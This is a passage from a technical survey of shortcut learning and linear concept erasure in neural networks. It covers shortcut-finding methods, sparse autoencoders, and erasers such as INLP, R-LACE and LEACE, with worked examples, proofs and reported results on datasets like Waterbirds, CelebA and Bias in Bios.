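the closest point to z that the base vectors can reach. They call p a prediction shortcut if the last layer, given p alone, returns the same answer as it did for z, both for an image that really belongs to that class and for one that doesn't. Training A minimises the last layer's loss on these answers, plus a penalty on the squared distance between p and z.

K limits how many independent directions the subspace can have. With too few, the subspace may miss part of the shortcut, and with too many it includes irrelevant information. In the extreme case, K = D and p = z, which satisfies the definition perfectly but identifies nothing, so the limit on K makes the method selective. The mistakes help to exclude core features, since the sparrow's features lower the score for "waterbird", but the objective does not guarantee that the subspace contains only the shortcut.

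The method then retrains the last layer on held-out images, rewarding a low loss on z and a high loss on p. It uses no group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50, in percent. The third dataset, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays labelled by whether they show any abnormality, with groups based on race and gender. The middle row gives results for the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, using class labels in place of group labels.

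| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 |
| Retraining the last layer | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 |

On Waterbirds and CheXpert, retraining the last layer on held-out images, without searching for a shortcut, produces nearly all of the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned matrix A with a random one on CheXpert, the method still did better than it did without the term for p. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the subspace contains the shortcut, although the 11-point advantage on CelebA is more persuasive.

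The best K on CheXpert was 6, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the dataset has six spurious attributes. But those attributes are the combinations of three racial categories and two genders. If race and gender shifted the representation independently, three directions would be enough, two for race and one for gender, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

### The geometric auditor

The "geometric auditor" of Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, starts from a stronger premise: shortcuts are linear, while the relationships a model ought to learn need a curved boundary. If so, a network without hidden layers can learn only the shortcuts, and its weights will reveal them. The auditor works on the input variables themselves. It fits an ordinary logistic regression and flags every input whose weight is more than twice the average, ignoring signs:

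|wᵢ| > 2 × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)/d.

The flagged inputs are deleted before the main network is trained.

Rodriguez-Alvarez tried this on the Adult Census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. The threshold was 8.71 and the weight on capital gains was 23.63. Without capital gains, a network needed at least 16 hidden neurons to recover an accuracy of about 82.7%. Adding large fake capital gains to the records of people with low incomes changed the original network's prediction in every case. It couldn't change the new network's predictions, because that network doesn't receive capital gains as an input. Changing the marital status in a record to "husband" was a more informative test, and it flipped 21.18% of predictions before capital gains was removed and 7.66% after.

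However, capital gains are a kind of income, and it is not obvious that a model predicting income should ignore them. A large weight shows that an input is a strong linear predictor, but so is a good core feature. Weights also depend on units, so recording capital gains in thousands of dollars would multiply the weight by a thousand unless the inputs are rescaled or the weights are penalised. With only two inputs, the rule can never flag either one, because the threshold is then |w₁| + |w₂|.

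The paper's synthetic test is an XOR problem with an added shortcut. The premise holds by construction, because the XOR label depends on whether two inputs differ, as in the earlier example s = ab, where a linear probe found nothing. The premise fails if the roles are reversed, so that the core feature is a single input c that always equals the label, and the shortcut is the product of two other inputs, a and b, and matches the label 95% of the time. The logistic regression then puts essentially all of its weight on c. The auditor deletes c, the core feature, and the main network, which has hidden layers, learns the shortcut ab.

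Real data doesn't support the premise much better. On Waterbirds, both the bird and the background are linear features to a good approximation. A model with only its last layer retrained classifies about 90% of the worst group correctly, so the bird must be linearly decodable. Fel and colleagues could suppress the background by penalising a single direction.

How complicated a shortcut is in the input doesn't determine whether it is linear in the representation. Some shortcuts in language can't be found by any linear model of the input. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One known shortcut is lexical overlap, which is how many words the two sentences share. A weighted sum of word counts can't measure overlap, because a word matters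 only if it occurs in both sentences. Lexical overlap might still be a single direction in a later layer, once the network has computed it.

Ravuru and Srivastava search for shortcuts using short programs instead of directions. A language model proposes each candidate as a program that returns true or false for a given text. The method keeps the candidates that are associated with a label, edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. The last step is needed because a classifier may not use a correlation that exists in the data. Of ten candidates from MNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six. This approach can find a shortcut whether or not it corresponds to a direction, provided that a person or model can write it as a rule.

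### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without anyone having to name them in advance. It is a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Using it to find a shortcut assumes that the shortcut will be one or a few of these features.

Two papers from 2025 use shortcut labels to choose which features to remove. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* sets to zero every feature whose average strength is at least τ higher on images with the shortcut than on images without it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* trains a gender probe on *Bias in Bios*, ranks the features by how much they contribute to the probe, and removes the top ones before training a new occupation classifier. This ranking measures how much the probe reads each feature,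 so it may include features that, like z₂ in the example above, only help the probe to cancel noise.

When there are no labels, a person can look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. *BlueGlass* (2025) did this for Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, and found a feature for hands. The feature was linked to detections of knives and mobile phones, even in pictures where the knife or phone was absent or hard to make out. A hand is no simpler to recognise than a knife, so this example also fits the geometric auditor's premise poorly.

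But looking only at the strongest examples can hide a shortcut. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to classify shapes in images where squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, and their positions showed no sign of the bias. Of six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left. This makes sense because an image gets the highest score when all its features are evidence for a square, and the shortcut is easier to see when the evidence conflicts.

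The most complete test so far concerns the chest drains discussed earlier. Fel and colleagues took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, half with a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They proceeded as follows:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the output of a frozen medical image encoder, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes.
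- They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, look at what each feature responded to and score it from 0 to 10. One prompt asked whether the feature marked a tube or drain, and the other asked only whether it marked something that was not evidence of a collapsed lung.
- They used the features that scored 8 or more to rank a further 600 X-rays. Within each class they paired the top 40% with the bottom 40% and took the average difference as the shortcut's direction.
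- They added up to seven more directions in which the pairs differed most, and trained a linear classifier with a penalty on using any of them.

The broader prompt yielded 38 features, including drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and the image's border. Ordinary training on the confounded X-rays gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced groups gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty that used the directions from the language model matched or exceeded 56.0%.

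This result is impressive because the language model was not given drain labels, but balancing the 600 X-rays by drain status still required them. Each test group also had only 25 patients, so one patient accounts for four percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

Eight directions worked better than one. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is either because drains vary in side, course and position, or because the features include several different shortcuts. It would be useful to know how many directions a shortcut occupies.

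### Why counting erased directions doesn't measure dimension

The obvious way to count the dimensions a network uses for a concept is to train a probe, project out its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats chance. The number of rounds is supposed to equal the number of dimensions, but it can be very large even for a single yes-or-no property. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the label was parity, the procedure erased an average of 140 directions from one language model, Pythia-160M, and 255 from another, Mamba-130M, with a cap of 256. Some runs reached the cap while a probe could still predict the label.

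Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved that such counts don't measure a property of the concept. Their main construction is the representation (s + an, n), where s and n are independent and normally distributed, the label is the sign of s, and a is any fixed number. When a = 0, the representation is (s, n). The first probe finds s, projection removes it, and the count is one. When a = 1, the representation is the example from earlier in this section. The first probe is z₁ − z₂, and projecting it out leaves s + 2n, which a second probe can still use to predict the label. Projecting out that second direction leaves nothing, so the count is two.

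Yet the two representations contain the same information, because subtracting z₂ from z₁ turns one into the other and adding it back reverses the change. A linear classifier can make the same predictions from either. In both, one direction is enough to predict the label, and an edit that removes one dimension can make the label unpredictable. Only the angles between directions differ, and the count depends on those angles because the projection is orthogonal.

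The proof holds for every nonzero a, but when a is close to zero, the second probe is barely better than chance and a practical stopping rule would miss the effect. The effect is easy to detect at a = 1. If s and n have equal variance, s + 2n explains one fifth of the variance in s, since 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. Jin and colleagues ran a version with two-dimensional s and n on 4,000 samples. After the first round, a new probe explained 19.5% of the variance on held-out data. All 20 runs went on to at least a second round, while none did when a = 0.

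The count can be further off when the representation has more dimensions. In an eight-dimensional representation of a concept that needs two directions, the count was two in the original coordinates. At each tested level of distortion from threefold up, all 50 changes of coordinates raised the count to eight, the whole space.

They saw the same dependence in a real network, the video model V-JEPA2. They took its representations of pictures of hands and erased directions that predicted whether a hand was touching an object. After ten rounds, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.665 in the original coordinates. When they stretched the representation before erasing, by up to ten times more in some directions than in others, the AUC was 0.776 on average. Rotations, which preserve angles, made no difference.

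A large count is therefore poor evidence that a network has spread a shortcut over many dimensions. It may also mean that the removal has destroyed useful information. In the two-entry example, the second round removes what remains of s but also removes n, so if n encoded the bird, the classifier would have no information left to use.

Jin and colleagues show that the count stops depending on the coordinates if the definition of a right angle changes with the coordinates. One way to do this is to treat two directions as perpendicular when the data's components along them are uncorrelated. In the eight-dimensional test, this gave the correct count, two, every time. But this definition ties the geometry to a particular dataset, and they do not consider it the only right choice. They recommend reporting the count together with the geometry, type of probe and stopping rule used to obtain it.

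## Linear guardedness and the methods that achieve it

Refitting probes until none works tests only indirectly whether a representation still holds linear information about a shortcut. If the shortcut has two values, we can test this directly by comparing the average representation of examples that have the shortcut with the average of those that don't. When the two averages are equal, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, though this depends on how "better" is measured.

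### The definition

A loss function measures how badly a linear predictor's score, w · z + b, fits the true value of s. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and logistic loss are convex, but the error rate, which only counts mistakes, is not. A constant predictor has w = 0, so it gives every input the same score.

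Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that a representation linearly guards s if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. An earlier definition by Ravfogel and colleagues, which can give very different results, requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the more common value.

### Why equal means are enough

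Suppose s is +1 in a share p of the examples and −1 in the rest, with 0 < p < 1. Let m₊ and m₋ be the means of the representation z in the two groups. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness, equal means (m₊ = m₋) and zero covariance between s and every entry of z are equivalent.

1. Equal means are the same as zero covariance. The covariance of s with an entry of z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Writing both in terms of the group means gives 2p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' means for that entry. Since p is neither 0 nor 1, the covariance is zero exactly when the means agree.
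2. Equal means imply guardedness. Take any linear predictor and replace each example's score with the average score of its group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the group averages are w · m₊ + b and w · m₋ + b, which are equal. So the replacement is a constant predictor, and it does at least as well as the original.
3. Guardedness implies equal means. Suppose the means differ. Under squared error, the best constant is the average of s. Add to it the small term ε(m₊ − m₋) · (z − μ), where μ is the mean of z. The expected loss changes by −2εA + ε²B, where A is the covariance of s with (m₊ − m₋) · z and B is the variance of (m₊ − m₋) · z. By step 1, A is 2p(1 − p) times the squared length of m₊ − m₋, which is positive, so a small enough ε lowers the loss. A linear predictor then beats the best constant, and z does not guard s.

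Belrose and colleagues use cross-entropy instead of squared error in the third step, so a logistic probe fitted to its optimum would also detect any difference in means. For an attribute with more than two values, the condition is that all groups have the same mean. For a continuous attribute, zero covariance still rules out useful linear prediction under squared error, but the result doesn't extend to every convex loss.

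Let c be the list of covariances between s and the entries of z. For a binary attribute, c points along m₊ − m₋, the direction that Pahde and colleagues call the pattern. An edit of the form r(z) = Pz + b changes the covariances to Pc, so by the theorem it guards s if and only if Pc = 0. The edit therefore has to remove only one direction for a binary attribute, and at most k − 1 directions for an attribute with k values. Two methods can both do this and still differ greatly in what else they remove.

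### INLP

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the procedure from the previous section, trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Null It Out* as a method for erasing an attribute. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined edit is also an orthogonal projection. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension.

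Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with words labeled as leaning male or female. A linear classifier predicted these labels with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas projecting out ten directions chosen by hand, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%. They also applied INLP with 300 classifiers to BERT representations of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

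The theorem implies that removing one direction is enough. INLP needs to remove more because a probe's weight vector generally isn't parallel to c. The earlier probe that used an uninformative entry to cancel noise is an example. Under squared error, a probe's weights are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of z, so projecting them out generally leaves part of c, which the next probe can use.

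A simple alternative is to project out m₊ − m₋ once. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this mean projection and reports that it guarded gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. In the paper's experiments, most of INLP's effects came after it had already linearly guarded gender.

### R-LACE

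Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat erasure as a game between two players. The eraser picks an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions, and tries to make the loss as high as possible. The adversary picks the weights w of a linear predictor and tries to make the loss as low as possible:

min over w, max over P, of the sum of loss(sᵢ, w · Pzᵢ).

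INLP optimizes only the adversary in this game, then removes the direction the adversary used. Solving the full game means finding a projection that leaves even the best adversary with a high loss.

Under squared error, the game's exact solution is to project out c, which for a binary attribute is mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for logistic loss. Optimising over projections directly is unreliable because they do not form a convex set, since the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) therefore lets the eraser use these averages as well. It alternates gradient steps for the adversary and the eraser, and after each eraser step it moves the matrix back to the nearest permitted one.

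They compared the two methods on *Bias in Bios*, using BERT without further training. The figures are accuracies in percent. Always guessing the more common gender gets 53.5%.

| Edit | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |

So most of INLP's loss in occupation accuracy was unnecessary. But R-LACE's advantage did not carry over to fairness. The classifier recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates, and a summary measure of this gap fell from 0.145 to 0.109 with R-LACE and to 0.099 when INLP removed 100 directions. Most of the gap remained with both methods, even though a linear probe could no longer predict gender from the classifier's input.

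Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small photographs from CelebA. When they erased "glasses", the edit put something like sunglasses on every face. This is a legitimate solution, because the edit only has to make the two groups look alike on average.

### LEACE

INLP, mean projection and R-LACE all use orthogonal projection, on the grounds that it moves each vector to the nearest point of the remaining subspace. Belrose and colleagues point out that guardedness requires only that P send c to zero, which leaves open which subspace the edited vectors should end up in.

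Their example, in the notation used here, is z = (n, n + s), where n and s are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only the second entry is correlated with s, so c = (0, 1), and orthogonal projection gives (n, 0). The squared distance between z and the result is (n + s)², which averages 2. But n is also in the first entry, so an edit can use it to restore the n that projection removes from the second. The output is then (n, n), which guards s equally well with an average squared distance of only 1.

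LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest such edit in the general case. Let R be the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix Σ, so that RR = Σ.

1. Whiten the data by subtracting the mean μ and multiplying by R⁻¹. The entries of the resulting vector are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance 1.
2. Find the whitened vector's component along R⁻¹c, which is its direction of covariance with s.
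3. Unwhiten that component by multiplying it by R, and subtract the result from z.

In one line,

r(z) = z − R Q R⁻¹(z − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto R⁻¹c. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of R⁻¹. If the attribute has several values, Q projects onto several directions.)

For a binary attribute the formula reduces to

r(z) = z − c × [g · (z − μ)] / (g · c), with g = Σ⁻¹c.

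The vector g holds the weights of the least-squares probe, so LEACE measures the attribute along the probe's direction and subtracts it along the pattern. A round of INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and mean projection uses the pattern for both.

No other affine edit that makes z uncorrelated with s changes the representation less. The edit replaces each entry of z with a weighted sum of the entries of z, which must be uncorrelated with s and have the smallest possible mean squared distance from the original entry. If covariance is treated as a dot product, "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular", and the closest permitted sum is a perpendicular projection. Whitening changes coordinates so that covariance becomes the ordinary dot product, which lets step 2 find this projection for every entry at once. Because each entry is separately as close as possible to its original, the solution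 is the same however the entries are weighted against each other. Belrose and colleagues proved that it minimises the average squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product.

LEACE needs attribute labels only for fitting. Belrose and colleagues give a second formula for cases where every input in use also has a label. It subtracts the part of z that a regression on s predicts, which changes z even less than LEACE does.

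*LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* repeated the *Bias in Bios* test with BERT. Among LEACE, R-LACE and INLP, only LEACE reduced a gender probe to chance accuracy with a small edit, and it was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. After the edit, occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between the genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement even though the vectors were still linearly guarded.

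### LEACE on a correlated label and shortcut

Let z = (y, s), where the label y and the shortcut s are each +1 or −1 equally often and are equal 90% of the time. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. So the covariance matrix Σ of z has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the covariances of z with s are c = (0.8, 1).

The square root R has rows (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. Multiplying it by itself gives 5/5 = 1 on the diagonal and 4/5 = 0.8 elsewhere, as it should. The three steps are then:

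1. The whitened vector is R⁻¹z = (√5/3)(2y − s, 2s − y).
2. The direction to remove is R⁻¹c = (1, 2)/√5, which already has length 1. The whitened vector's component along it is (1/3)[(2y − s) + 2(2s − y)] = s.
3. Unwhitening that component gives s × R(1, 2)/√5 = s × (0.8, 1). Subtracting this from (y, s) leaves

r(z) = (y − 0.8s, 0).

| y | s | Share of the data | y − 0.8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
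| +1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

Among examples with s = +1, nine in ten have the value 0.2 and one in ten has −1.8, so the mean is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. The signs are reversed for examples with s = −1, so their mean is −0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. Because the means are equal, the edited representation linearly guards s. But each of the four values occurs with only one value of s, so a lookup table could still recover s perfectly.

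Deleting only the second entry would leave y, which still predicts s. The first round of INLP does this because the best probe for s uses only the second entry. The second round then projects out the first entry as well, leaving (0, 0). Mean projection does better. Like LEACE, it leaves a multiple of y − 0.8s, but it spreads this over both entries, with an average squared change of 1.78 compared with 1.64 for LEACE. Both methods alter the core feature, since the label's own entry is no longer simply y.

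### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers convex losses but not the accuracy of a threshold. In the table, a threshold at zero predicts s correctly 90% of the time, because y − 0.8s always has the same sign as y, which matches s in 90% of examples. By the accuracy-based definition in *Null It Out*, this representation is not guarded. A logistic probe doesn't find the threshold because a positive weight on the entry would slightly reduce the loss on each of the 90% of examples near zero, but increase it much more on each of the other 10%, which lie nine times as far from zero on the wrong side. These effects cancel at a weight of zero.

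Ranking measures have the same problem. A random example with s = +1 has a higher value than a random example with s = −1 in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative by AUC when the means are equal. It also warns against the common check of fitting a logistic probe on the data used to fit LEACE and confirming that its AUC is 0.5. An optimal probe gives every one of those examples the same score, so the AUC is 0.5 by construction and is not evidence about new data.

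On new data the means are only approximately equal, because LEACE estimates them from a sample. He and colleagues applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, using four pretrained image encoders. On the fitting data, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of people who were not in the fitting data, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, which is slightly above chance. When the attribute's original signal is strong, the squared size of the remaining difference in means grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so rare attributes in large representations are the hardest to guard.

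A larger leak can appear when the correlation between label and shortcut changes, which is the change people remove shortcuts to prepare for. Suppose we apply the eraser from the worked example to new data where y and s are independent. Examples with s = +1 now have the values 0.2 and −1.8 equally often, with a mean of −0.8, while those with s = −1 have a mean of 0.8. A linear probe trained on the new data could therefore predict the shortcut again. This happens even without sampling error, because the eraser subtracts 0.8s, and 0.8 was the covariance in the old data.

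The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, as the four values show. Even a classifier with a linear last layer can reveal a guarded attribute if it has several classes, because it draws several linear boundaries at once. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) constructs a case in which the predicted classes together reveal a guarded binary attribute.

A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase one numerical property of the data after the network's first block. A new linear probe at that point explained essentially none of the property's variance, compared with 90.3% before the edit. One attention step later, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited network. The study leaves open whether the network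 rebuilt the representation that LEACE had erased or formed a different one. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that in image classifiers, a visual cue may keep influencing the decision even when a probe can hardly detect it, for instance because other units also carry its effects. Editing the input to the last layer avoids the problem of nonlinear later layers, since only a linear classifier follows.

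### Erasing part of speech from language models

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to test how much language models rely on information about a word's part of speech, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. If erasing this information makes a model much worse at predicting words, the model was presumably using it.

One experiment compared LEACE with INLP by erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and measuring how well it filled in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than guessing. The results also differed on where the information matters most. LEACE's effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas INLP's was greatest at layer 6. Because INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to know how much of its effect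 comes from removing part-of-speech information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found that in two of three tests, INLP harmed the main task less than random projections did, which makes its effects hard to interpret. This didn't happen with LEACE or mean projection.

If a concept is erased from only one layer, later layers can recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech from the input to every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, applying each one before fitting the next, because each edit changes what later layers receive. In some models this made the activations grow until the computation broke down, because the LEACE edit, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen vectors. They solved this by averaging LEACE with an orthogonal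 eraser where necessary. The average still erases the concept, because if two matrices both send c to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

The table shows the prediction loss in bits per byte for four of the seven models tested. Lower is better. SAL is an orthogonal eraser that guards the same information, and the random control projects out the same number of randomly chosen directions. The last row is the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

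| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute the difference between LEACE and SAL to collateral damage and note that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL.

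The same worry applies to LEACE, though less strongly. The random control is a weak comparison, because a few random directions probably account for much less of the variation in the activations than the directions that separate nouns from verbs. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models also did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic and earlier words of a text, so the edits must have disrupted something else too.

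## Erasing a shortcut that is correlated with the label

Erasing a shortcut can damage the core features even when the two occupy separate linear subspaces. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so features that predict the label also predict the shortcut. In the last section's example, the label and the shortcut had separate entries, but LEACE still replaced y with y − 0.8s. Probes have a related problem, which affects INLP and adversarial training.

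### How core features get into a probe

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a case in which a probe for the shortcut should have no reason to use core features. They make three assumptions:

1. Some entries of the representation depend only on the core features, and the rest depend only on the shortcut.
2. The shortcut's entries separate its two values perfectly with a linear boundary, so using core features can't make the probe more accurate.
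3. Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the shortcut's entries (the margin points), the core features also separate the two values of the shortcut linearly.

Under these assumptions, a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, always puts some weight on the core features. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on linearly separable data.

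The proof starts with a probe that uses only the shortcut and moves a little of its weight onto the core features, keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. If the shortcut keeps 99% of its weight, the core features can have a weight of about 14%, because 0.99² + 0.14² ≈ 1. With smaller shifts, the core features gain even more weight for each unit the shortcut loses, so a small enough shift moves every margin point further from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they started further away than the margin points, so the new probe still has a larger margin than the original.

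The third assumption is easier to meet than it sounds. About 85% of the Waterbirds training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, so if only a few water images lie closest to the boundary, they may well all show waterbirds. If the core features have more dimensions than there are margin points, some linear function of those features will almost always separate the points, whatever their labels.

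For example, let the first entry of z be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the second measure how watery the background is. In the four images below, the rare combinations happen to have the more extreme backgrounds.

| Image | z | First entry after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Waterbird over land | (1, −2) | 1.6 |
| Landbird over water | (−1, 2) | −1.6 |
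| Landbird over land | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

A probe for water that uses only the second entry has a margin of 1, but the max-margin probe points along (1, 2) and has a margin of 1.34. INLP projects out that direction, which makes the first entry depend on the background as well as the bird. Suppose the network's last layer classified birds by the sign of the first entry and so ignored the background. For a waterbird over an especially watery background, z = (1, 3), the projection changes the first entry from 1 to −0.4, and the same last layer now classifies the bird as a landbird.

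Further rounds of INLP can't repair this, because no projection restores what an earlier one removed. If the two common groups make up 90% of the images, the first entry now averages 0.2 over water and −0.2 over land, so a second probe is still more accurate than a constant guess. Projecting out that probe's direction leaves (0, 0) for every image. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that the first step mixes core features with the shortcut, and that enough further steps can destroy the whole representation. In the extreme case where the probe uses only core features, the first step damages them and leaves the shortcut untouched.

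### Erasing from a classifier that ignores the shortcut

To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier on examples that all had the same shortcut value, such as sentences without negation words, so it couldn't learn the shortcut. They then fitted INLP on data where the label and shortcut were correlated, and applied it while keeping the classifier fixed. A good eraser should barely change these classifiers' predictions.

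| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | The author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | The length of the sentence |

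They varied how often the label and shortcut matched, starting from 50%, where the two are uncorrelated. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every match rate, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. On the real datasets, with any correlation, INLP reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing for the MultiNLI classifier and to below 60% for the two Twitter classifiers.

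As a precaution, practitioners usually stop INLP when accuracy on the main task starts to drop. On Synthetic-Text with a match rate of 80%, that happened in the seventh round. By then, changing the length of a sentence changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before any erasure, so stopping there left the classifier more reliant on the shortcut.

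A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that a network was using the erased feature, since these classifiers had ignored it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial methods train the encoder to help a classifier predict the label and to prevent a probe from predicting the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can fail for a similar reason. An encoder that outputs only core features still lets the probe do better than chance, because the core features predict the shortcut. An encoder that mixes in a little of the shortcut can give the label classifier a larger margin without changing the probe's accuracy. Under further assumptions about the margin points, the mixed encoder also has the lower combined loss, so training tends to produce it.

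On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy to about the match rate, as perfect removal would, since core features alone predict the shortcut that well. But the classifier still relied on negation words, though less than after ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues found this by comparing its accuracy on the rare groups with that of a classifier trained without the shortcut. On the other three datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance on the shortcut. When they applied it to a MultiNLI classifier that did not use negation words, the classifier began to use them.

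Kumar and colleagues suspect that every probe-based method will fail in similar ways. Their proof doesn't cover LEACE, which uses covariances instead of training a probe, but the correlation between the shortcut and the label still limits what LEACE can achieve.

### Why no linear eraser can do everything

Ideally, an eraser would achieve linear guardedness, achieve it separately among examples with the same label (task-conditional guardedness), and keep the label linearly decodable. But He and colleagues proved that no representation can have all three properties when the label and shortcut are correlated.

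Guardedness means equal averages, so the proof takes one line. If task-conditional guardedness holds, the mean of the edited representation depends only on the label. Call it m₁ for waterbirds and m₀ for landbirds. Let π₊ be the share of waterbirds among images with water, and π₋ their share among images with land. Then

mean over water − mean over land = (π₊ − π₋)(m₁ − m₀).

Linear guardedness requires the left side to be zero. If the label and the shortcut are correlated, π₊ − π₋ is not zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. No linear classifier can then predict the label better than a constant.

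LEACE's output, y − 0.8s, is linearly guarded and keeps some information about the label, so it must vary with the shortcut among examples with the same label. For waterbirds, it is 0.2 over water and 1.8 over land. Deleting the shortcut's entry instead leaves y, which is the same over both backgrounds for a given label. But y is not linearly guarded, because its means over water and over land differ by (π₊ − π₋)(m₁ − m₀) = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

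When removing a shortcut, it is usually better to keep the information about the label y. A bird classifier shouldn't treat two waterbirds differently because of their backgrounds, but it does no harm if its correct answers correlate with water. The choice is harder in hiring, where someone may want the predictions to be independent of gender.

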